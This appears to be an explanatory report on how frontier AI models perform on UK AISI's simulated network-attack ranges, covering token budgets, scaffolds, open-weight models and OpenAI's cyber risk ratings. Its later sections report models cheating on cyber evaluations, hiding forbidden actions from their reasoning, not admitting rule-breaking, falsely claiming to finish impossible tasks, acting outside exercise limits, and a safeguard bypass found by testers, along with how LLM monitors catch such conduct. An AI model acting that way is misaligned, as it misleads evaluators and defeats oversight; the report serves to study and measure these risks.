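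### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. In June, Epoch AI still listed every other model with zero completions in ten attempts on that range.

According to Epoch AI, the weaker version was an early internal checkpoint. Anthropic released the stronger version on 7 April to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find flaws in their own software. AISI's April result therefore seems to come from a weaker model than the one those organisations already had.

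The rise from three completions to six could still be chance. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 37 per cent, and for the rise from zero to three on Cooling Tower it is about 21 per cent. The case for a real improvement is stronger because both results rose and other tests support it. On Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks, the later checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index includes AISI's ranges, so it is not fully independent, but the later checkpoint also made large gains on separate tests of exploit development.

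A test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, so a newer version can quickly make a reported failure out of date. In April, the Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI had tested could not complete Cooling Tower, but this was not true of Mythos Preview in general. A reported success is more lasting evidence because it shows that at least one version could do the task, though a later version might lose the ability or refuse to use it.

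### The July assessment

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. They wrote that completing The Last Ones was no longer limited to a small set of models, and that the most capable models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

They did not name those models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a chart that AISI published the same month, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 second. On average, both nearly completed the simulation. They are probably the two models with six and seven completions, although the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview also had six.

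Average scores are so close to 32 that the range can do little to separate stronger models. AISI had warned in April that test networks without defences would stop distinguishing between the best models. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt on the hardened Zero Energy range, which two GPT-6 models solved.

Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the leaders. It completed about 170 steps over ten attempts, including 32 in the successful one, so the other nine averaged about 15. The gap between its one completion and the best model's seven is unlikely to be chance. If the two models were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would have a probability of about 2 per cent by Fisher's test. OpenAI also first reported one completion in ten for GPT-5.5, so the average number of steps is a more informative comparison between that model and Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 got about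 five steps further on average.

The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading US models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the test's most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any program on the target), while the strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones, so that attack probably does not require exploit development at this level.

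UK AISI and CAISI described the results as preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. They also switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models, so the results compare what the models can do. The public versions of the US models would refuse or block more.

### What open weights change

Moonshot AI later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private machines, modify it and pass on copies.

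This removes most of a developer's control over misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them, ban users or withdraw the model, but can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computer. Before release, developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse that training.

The open models that AISI tested rarely refused tasks, so there was little refusal behaviour to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally declined a task, but safeguards hardly affected the evaluations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

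Open weights also have benefits, which AISI acknowledges. A hospital, for instance, could run a model without sending patient data to another company, and no supplier could change the model without warning. Because the weights stay fixed, two laboratories can also test exactly the same version, which avoids the confusion that surrounded Mythos Preview.

AISI estimated that an attempt using the full token budget would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, and got less far through The Last Ones than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

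Kimi K3 is free to download but hard to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Even at half a byte each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many users would have to rent the hardware or pay a hosting company, which could add its own checks.

### How far behind are the open models?

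In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It matched open models with older closed models that had similar scores and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on isolated tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

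AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer ranges than isolated tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate is based on only two recent open models.

A more serious limitation is that the closed models used for comparison came out before the large jump in April. AISI said its results could not show whether open models would repeat the gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It did not predict that open models would match GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026, as adding four to seven months to April would suggest.

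Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has also completed the range. Moonshot announced it just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do so, so the lag looks short if one completion is enough. By average steps completed, however, Kimi K3 was close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months old by then, so the lag looks longer.

Later estimates do not settle how far open models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3, a newer open model, with closed models on Epoch's cyber index. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, found a narrower gap in scores using two simulated attacks on company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks and Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model for trusted partners, completed 81 per cent, according to a Russian-language news item, The Geek's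 *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. That gap of eight percentage points cannot be converted into months without scores for older models on the same tests.

### Is the skill a by-product of general progress?

AISI thinks attack skills are a by-product of general improvements in models. If so, models from different companies should acquire these skills around the time they become good at other long tasks, whether or not anyone trains them to attack networks.

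The completions fit this view, since models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI all finished The Last Ones within about three and a half months. Models have also improved at ordinary software work at a similar pace to cyber tasks. AISI measures the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

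But two skills can improve together because developers train for both. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, a blog post from 11 April 2026, offers this kind of explanation for Anthropic's model. The writer, who had no inside information, suspects that the jump came mainly from dedicated reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and not from a research breakthrough or a larger model. GPT-5.5's similar result two weeks later is consistent with this explanation, since OpenAI could have trained its model in the same way.

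Import AI found that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on general benchmarks, yet it was more than 11 steps behind the strongest US models on The Last Ones. If attack skills were simply a by-product of general ability, a model that close on general benchmarks should have got further.

The Decoder suggests distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so the copied material would contain plenty of programming and very little hacking. If so, general training got Kimi K3 about halfway through the attack, and the rest needed more specific training. But the allegation is unproven. Import AI also noticed some brittleness in Kimi K3, so a simpler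 possibility is that its benchmark scores exaggerate its general ability and its cyber results are about what one would expect.

GLM-5.2, by contrast, is further behind in general ability than on cyber. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber. That makes it about six months behind in general and four months behind on cyber. Open models as a group show the reverse, with an average lag since January of four months on general ability, according to Epoch AI, and a lag of six to seven months on cyber, according to Barry. The two abilities tend to rise together, but neither predicts the other to within a few months.

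Results from other large developers are just as ambiguous. On a set of long attack scenarios built by Irregular, Mythos Preview completed 29 per cent of its attempts, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none, according to scores Epoch AI collected. Meta and Google may have done less training on security tasks, or their models may have been weaker at long tasks in general. Gemini 3 Pro was also several months older than Mythos Preview.

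Comparing finished models cannot separate these causes, because the models differ in size, training data and methods. A direct test would be to train only one of two copies of a model on security tasks, then run both on the same range.

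## Do the test conditions overstate or understate what GPT-5.5 can do?

The test conditions probably understate how far GPT-5.5 can get in The Last Ones, because AISI used a simple scaffold and ended each attempt at 100 million tokens, although progress was still rising at that point. But they overstate what an ordinary customer could make the model do, because AISI tested a version that refused fewer requests than the public one. A model can also inflate its score by taking forbidden shortcuts. GPT-5.5 sometimes tried this on isolated tasks, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no known case in which a shortcut inflated a published result.

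### The 100-million-token limit

The AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) explains that the 100-million-token limit counts what the model reads as well as what it writes. A scaffold normally resends the record of earlier actions to the model at every turn, so the same text can count many times. An attempt that uses the whole budget therefore contains much less than 100 million tokens of new material.

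OpenAI reports that AISI found that performance was still rising at the token limit, both on the ranges and on the isolated tasks, where the limit was 50 million tokens. AISI expected higher limits to improve the results. In May, AISI added that recent models gain the most from extra tokens.

Some models stop improving as their token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much further five models got on The Last Ones as the budget doubled from 50 million to 100 million tokens. Three were still making progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't do the remaining steps. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, at a high average that was still short of the full 32 steps.

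GPT-5.5 was not one of the five. It averaged about 22 steps, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint, which AISI found was still improving at 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 would therefore probably have completed more steps, and perhaps more whole attacks, with a larger token budget, though the slope of the curve at the limit does not show how many more.

With a much lower token limit, the test would not have shown that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Running many short attempts would not have made up for a low limit. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one of 100 million, but all ten would have ended before the model could finish.

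### What larger budgets change

AISI and Irregular studied larger budgets before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each organisation ran models released up to November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one cycle of action and result. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow.

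Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the average success rate, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 5 to 10 million. Gains continue at large budgets, but each one requires twice as many additional tokens as the last. AISI cautioned that it could not say exactly how much of the effect came from the scaffold rather than the models.

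In its July study, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for each of 78 isolated cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones fits this pattern, at 30 million tokens for an estimated 20 hours of expert work, or 1.5 million per hour.

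The token budget also has a large effect on AISI's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that GPT-5.5 was among the models AISI plotted, but the 14-hour figure describes the leading models as a group. That figure is also very rough, because it is longer than any of AISI's isolated tasks.

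Extra tokens help little on some tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, from the usual 16 million or so tokens to about 30 million, the success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work. A model attacking a network can do this often, for example by seeing whether a login works, so the gains on isolated cyber tasks are a reasonable guide to the gains on the simulated network.

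But they are a poor guide to how much a larger budget would help. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper on AI agents and token budgets, found that successes on a given task tend to fall within a narrow band of budgets. The average across many tasks can rise smoothly because each task has its own band. The Last Ones is a single task, so doubling its budget might produce several more completions or none.

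### What a full-length attempt costs

A full-length attempt cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. These figures do not apply to GPT-5.5. Its cost would depend on OpenAI's prices and on the split between tokens read and tokens written, because companies usually charge different rates for each.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, ten attempts at $85 each would cost $850, which would be $850 per success if one succeeded, $425 if two did and about $283 if three did.

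OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5's average cost per success on Irregular's long attack scenarios was 2.7 times lower than GPT-5.4's. Its average success rate was almost three times as high, so most of the saving probably came from fewer failures rather than cheaper attempts.

At these prices, a well-funded group could exceed the 100-million-token limit, which is a choice that keeps testing affordable and results comparable. McFadyen and colleagues write about AI tests in general that results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, while those at small budgets indicate what everyone else could.

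### The simple scaffold

AISI's scaffold for The Last Ones uses ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. McFadyen and colleagues describe it as a standard agent with a set of security tools. A model can read far less than 100 million tokens at once, so the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary, which may leave out a detail that becomes important hours later.

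In May, AISI said that its simple scaffold and the low token limit on its isolated tasks artificially reduce success rates. It accepts this because a fixed set-up lets it compare models. OpenAI also treats its capability test results as a lower bound, since different instructions, further training or another scaffold could bring out more capability. Neither organisation says how much better GPT-5.5 would have done on The Last Ones with a better scaffold.

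Faults in a test can also lower a score. AISI reads the records of attempts partly to find bugs that can stop a model from solving a task it could otherwise solve.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found no sign of sandbagging in tests it designed to provoke that behavior. The finding is hard to interpret because the model's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in about half of the samples on one test. Still, there is no evidence that GPT-5.5 held back on the range.

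In the range tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, AISI told the model whether it had completed the whole attack, though not how far it had got. This may have made the task easier, because a real intruder receives no such message. The advantage was probably small, since a real intruder can usually see whether they have reached what they were looking for. This kind of feedback also made no significant difference to the success rate on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands.

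### Testing with fewer refusals

If the completions came from the checkpoint with fewer refusals, the success rate measures GPT-5.5's ability, not a customer's chance of getting it to complete an attack, because a customer would face more refusals as well as OpenAI's public safeguards.

The model's ability is still worth measuring because OpenAI can loosen the restrictions for a group of users without making the model more capable, as it largely did with the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. A test of the public version alone would have to be repeated after each such change.

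If OpenAI reduced the refusals through extra training, that training could also have slightly altered other abilities, so the two checkpoints might differ in skill as well as in how often they refuse.

### Attempts to break the rules

AI models sometimes cheat on tests. AISI defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and that reaches the goal in a way the task should not permit. The term does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

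AISI's study of cheating by AI models, published on 21 July 2026, examined five models on isolated cyber tasks that allow hacking only within set limits. All five tried to break the rules without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates at which they tried.

| Model | Share of runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
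| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 per cent |

GPT-5.4's figure is 67 of 475 runs. If GPT-5.5 also made 475 runs, its rate corresponds to about 54 of them. Common attempts included looking for answers online, probing the test software and interfering with systems outside the exercise. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it made such attempts, and suspects that training methods matter more.

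AISI used a language model to read the reasoning and actions in each run, label individual actions, and judge whether the model being tested had broken the rules at any point. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also estimated how many cases the monitor missed by checking it against examples that people had already identified.

AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. This is accurate only if any remaining false alarms are rare, since they would inflate the rates. GPT-5.5's rate may be more of an undercount than some other models' rates because AISI did not have full access to its reasoning, so the monitor probably had less evidence to use.

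Full access would not have solved the problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, since they did not consistently admit what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Such false reports should not affect results on the range, because AISI's software checks each step.

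The 11.4 per cent rate includes attempts to break the rules that failed and those in runs where the model never found the flag, so it is not the share of GPT-5.5's successes that were false. It also comes from isolated tasks and may be different on The Last Ones. If it were the same, about one of the ten attempts on the range would have included some rule-breaking.

It can be hard to say what counts as a shortcut on a cyber range. A model would show real skill if it found a weakness the designers had overlooked and used it within the simulated network, but not if it got its answer from the software running the test. Step-by-step scoring makes the second case easier to notice, because it would show that an attempt had reached the end without the usual steps in between.

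### What manual review can guarantee

AISI says that people review the transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) from all its published capability evaluations, which include GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones. It also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports.

It is useful evidence because it means that people with access to the records looked for inflated scores and know of none that remain. The range is also easier to review than a large set of isolated tasks. GPT-5.5 completed at most three of the ten attempts behind each published count, so reviewers could concentrate on the completed ones.

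But the assurance doesn't rule out a shortcut that the reviewers failed to recognise. The records are long, and those for GPT-5.5 don't include its full reasoning. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an earlier review of 6,390 transcripts and notes that many transcripts from AISI's safety tests run to dozens of pages. An attempt on the range can last far longer than an isolated task. AISI also expects its detection methods to become less effective as models improve.

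A week after publishing the study, AISI discovered that models in a different cyber evaluation had acted outside the limits of the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says that general security monitoring detected this after the fact, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is not evidence against GPT-5.5's result, but AISI then began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that its earlier checks might have missed.

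### How much scoring rules can matter

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, is an extreme example of rule-breaking affecting a score. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon, the length of software tasks the model could complete with 50 per cent reliability, in three ways.

| How METR treated the runs with rule-breaking | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
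|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts such runs as failures. Counting them as successes makes the estimate more than 20 times larger, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

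The effect on The Last Ones would be much smaller. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to many tasks, and a few results on the longest ones can change it a lot. AISI's count is the number of attempts that reached the final step, so rejecting one completion would lower it by one. That would leave GPT-5.5 with two completions if the original count was three, but none if it was one, as OpenAI first published.

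## What does completing the whole attack demonstrate?

Completing the simulated attack shows that GPT-5.5 can, at least sometimes, link many steps into a whole attack without human help. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI judged that the result may indicate that the model can autonomously carry out end-to-end attacks on at least small company networks with weak security, to which someone has already gained access.

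### What each qualifier rests on

OpenAI wrote that the result "may indicate" such an ability when GPT-5.5 had completed the attack once in ten attempts, all on a single network. AISI had been more definite about Mythos Preview, writing after three completions that the result "indicates" such an ability. The difference in wording doesn't show that Mythos Preview is more capable, because one and three completions in ten are too close to separate the two models.

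"Autonomous" means that nobody helped the model during the attempt. People still chose the target, set the objective and connected the model to the network, so the result is not evidence that GPT-5.5 would start an attack on its own initiative.

The word "small" reflects the size of the range, which has about 20 hosts in four subnets. It is unclear whether a larger network would be harder to attack. An intruder would have more to explore and remember, but also more places that might have a weakness.

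"Weak security" covers both the weaknesses planted in the range and the lack of anyone watching it. The examples in AISI's conclusion (no active defences, minimal monitoring and slow response) all concern the lack of anyone watching. The planted weaknesses matter too, because without them the model would have no route to follow, even on an unwatched network. AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview included both, describing the target systems as vulnerable as well as weakly defended.

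These examples also go slightly beyond the test, because even a company with minimal monitoring and a slow response has some defense, whereas The Last Ones had no monitoring or response at all. AISI presumably assumes that such a company would react too late to stop the attack.

The simulated attack starts with a connection to the company's network, so completing it shows what GPT-5.5 can do once someone has already gained access. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested the two halves of an attack separately. One set of tasks used 110 flaws in 15 web applications, a common way into a company. The other began after the break-in, on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the tasks that followed a break-in.

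The lower figure suggests that getting into a network is a substantial task, which The Last Ones leaves out. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would get into only one company in six, because the model had to find as many flaws as possible in each application, while an intruder needs only one that provides a foothold.

"At least" means that the result is a minimum. The range has nothing harder than its 32 steps, so completing it cannot show the limit of the model's ability. GPT-5.5's progress was also still rising at the token limit. But the result does not show that the model can complete an attack on every office network, since it got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower.

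### What isolated tasks leave out

An isolated task is known in advance to contain a problem that can be solved. A long attack also requires the model to choose what to work on, keep track of what it has found, detect when an action has failed, and use one result to reach the next.

Suppose the intruder at the estate agency finds a password on the reception computer. An isolated task could test the ability to find it. In the full attack, the intruder must also realise that the password might work in the accounts department. If it fails there, they must work out whether the password is wrong or the account lacks permission, because each problem calls for a different next step.

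Models often fail at this kind of work. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the company's set of long attack scenarios, lists typical failures: losing track of the situation, choosing the wrong branch, following a plan into a dead end, and not fixing problems the model itself has caused. Irregular says models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order.

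In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts on isolated tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but it solved none of the long scenarios. Irregular calls this the composition gap. The model could usually carry out the individual techniques but could not reliably sequence them and adapt when something went wrong.

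Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same gap between models of similar technical skill. GLM-5.2 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on well-defined tasks but solved none of the long scenarios, where Opus 4.6 did better. This is good evidence that carrying out a long attack is a partly separate ability, and that a high score on isolated tasks would not have been enough to predict that GPT-5.5 would complete the whole attack.

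Irregular argues that tests of isolated tasks underestimate the risk because they hide these failures. For GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-5.2, such tests seem to have overestimated the risk, since their scores made them look better at whole attacks than they were. The tests would underestimate the risk from a model that was unusually good at long tasks for its level of technical skill.

CAISI's tests are weak evidence that GPT-5.5 improved more at sustained work than at individual techniques. OpenAI reports that CAISI's security experts tested the model on finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets, and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, which GPT-5.3-Codex failed to do in five attempts.

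However, completing the attack does not show that the model planned well. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's higher pass rate on OpenAI's own cyber ranges to persistence. When a failed action only uses up tokens, a persistent model can make many poor choices and still finish. GPT-5.5 planned and recovered from errors well enough to complete the attack, but a company that noticed failed actions might have given it fewer chances.

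### Doing it once and doing it reliably

A single completion shows that a model can do a task, and a success rate measures how often it does. Irregular's scenarios provide both measures for several OpenAI models.

Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds new networks for them. It keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have learned the answers in training. Some include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, or monitoring tools that react to its actions. These scenarios cover parts of an attack that The Last Ones leaves out, though Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a working company.

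The table adds results for two later models, from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that every scenario counts equally towards the average.

| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success rate, all scenarios | Average on the solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
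| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 | 9 per cent | about 20 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 | 26 per cent | about 41 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28 per cent | about 44 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59 per cent | about 66 per cent |

Most of GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 came from greater reliability. On the scenarios each model solved at least once, GPT-5.5 succeeded about twice as often. It still failed more than half its attempts on those scenarios, and it never solved the other four.

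Irregular judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was still unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. GPT-5.5's scores were almost the same, so the judgement presumably applies to it too. GPT-6 Astra then roughly doubled the average score, which suggests that the unreliability was specific to the models of spring and summer 2026, not a lasting limit of language models.

Liu and colleagues also concluded that current systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The systems' results varied between repeated runs, and they often failed at chains of several steps. More specific hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate after a break-in from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent, so some of its failures came from not knowing where to look. It still failed at more than half of the tasks with the hints, so it had other difficulties too.

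How much reliability matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who will take money from any company can try many of them and ignore the failures, so a success rate of one in five may be enough. A spy who needs documents from a particular ministry may get only one chance, because a failed attempt can alert the target.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the company's scores measure how well the model can assist with reasoning, not how effective it would be in a real attack. One reason is the model's limited operational security, the practice of keeping an attack from being noticed or traced. Irregular expected the improvement to help novices and moderately skilled attackers most, and to help experts with narrow parts of their work.

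### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and not Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The policy concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two thresholds for cyber capability, and a model can reach either in more than one way.

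| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | The model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| One way to reach it | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finding and building working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention |
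| Another way to reach it | Automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations | Devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Have strong safeguards against misuse before release, and protect the model from theft | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it. A hardened target is a system whose owners have configured and patched it to leave few weaknesses.

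The Last Ones is not a hardened target, so completing it does not by itself meet either threshold. The completion also did not change OpenAI's rating. The company had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High, although neither completed the range. Irregular describes High as a conservative position that early warning signs can trigger, so a High rating does not mean that OpenAI has seen a model do everything in the definition.

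OpenAI used VulnLMP, a long-running test of vulnerability research, to find out whether GPT-5.5 was Critical. The model had access to the source code of widely used, hardened software, including web browsers. It could follow many lines of investigation at once and continue for days. OpenAI counted a crash only as a lead, because many bugs that crash a program do not let an attacker control it. For stronger results, it required evidence that a separate system could confirm.

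GPT-5.5 kept these campaigns going for several days and explained the causes of the crashes it found. Its best runs produced credible leads in hardened software, and some of those runs gave it partial control over the program's behaviour. But it never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI says the model searched widely enough but was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work and at turning a crash into something an attacker could use.

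This is fairly direct evidence on the first way of reaching Critical, which requires working exploits in many hardened systems. The evidence is weaker on the second, which requires devising novel attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI argues that a model with limited ability to find and exploit new flaws cannot yet do this. But the framework's examples of novel operations include new ways of controlling machines after a break-in, which need not involve a new flaw. A test on a hardened company network would have measured this ability more directly.

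A failed test also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, and later evidence made GPT-5.5 look somewhat stronger. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on current commercial and open-source products, with no planted flaws and no attack route worked out in advance. The model found serious, previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in several mobile phones. Irregular added that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe of the flaws found in the evaluation.

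This does not overturn GPT-5.5's High rating. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Irregular considered slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, solved only 19 of the 197 challenges in that test and showed clear limits against hardened targets. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High as well, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical, according to Mathrubhumi.

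### The case for alarm

Many companies have weak security. Computer Weekly reports that only 30 per cent of businesses in a UK government survey said they followed Cyber Essentials, a government scheme of basic protections such as installing updates and controlling access. Security at small businesses may be getting worse, as Compare the Cloud's *UK cyber breaches survey 2026* describes a marked decline in their basic practices. Their networks are the most likely to resemble The Last Ones in size.

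But a company can ignore the scheme and still install its updates, and a survey cannot show whether a company's weaknesses combine to give an attacker full control. So nobody knows how many real networks are as exposed as the simulated one. This is only partly reassuring, because even a small share of British businesses would be thousands of companies.

GPT-5.5 is also easy to obtain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced its release to paying ChatGPT users and in Codex on 23 April, and developers got access through OpenAI's API a day later. OpenAI charged developers $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those rates, an attempt of 100 million tokens would cost $500 if the model only read text, and each million tokens it wrote instead would add $25. That is little compared with the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time, even if several attempts fail.

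Axios argued that officials and operators of critical infrastructure had less time to strengthen their systems than they had expected when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI answers that wide access also helps defenders, who can use the same skills to find weaknesses before an attacker does. This is true for companies with staff to run the model and repair what it finds. A small business with no security team gains much less and may be the easiest to attack.

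### The case for caution

AISI set out to measure GPT-5.5's unrestricted ability, but ordinary customers use the model with restrictions. The public version refuses requests that would clearly enable harm. Separate software monitors conversations about cybersecurity and blocks high-risk answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show signs of misuse.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

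| Level | Intended users | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by default | The general public and ordinary businesses | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals for defensive work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group doing specialised work, such as authorised attacks on their own systems | The most permissive, with stronger checks on users and accounts |

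AISI found a general way past these safeguards before the launch. OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI says that the final version blocked every serious bypass its other outside testers had found and verified. This shows that OpenAI fixed known problems, but not how many others remain. The safeguards probably stop casual misuse and slow down more determined attackers.

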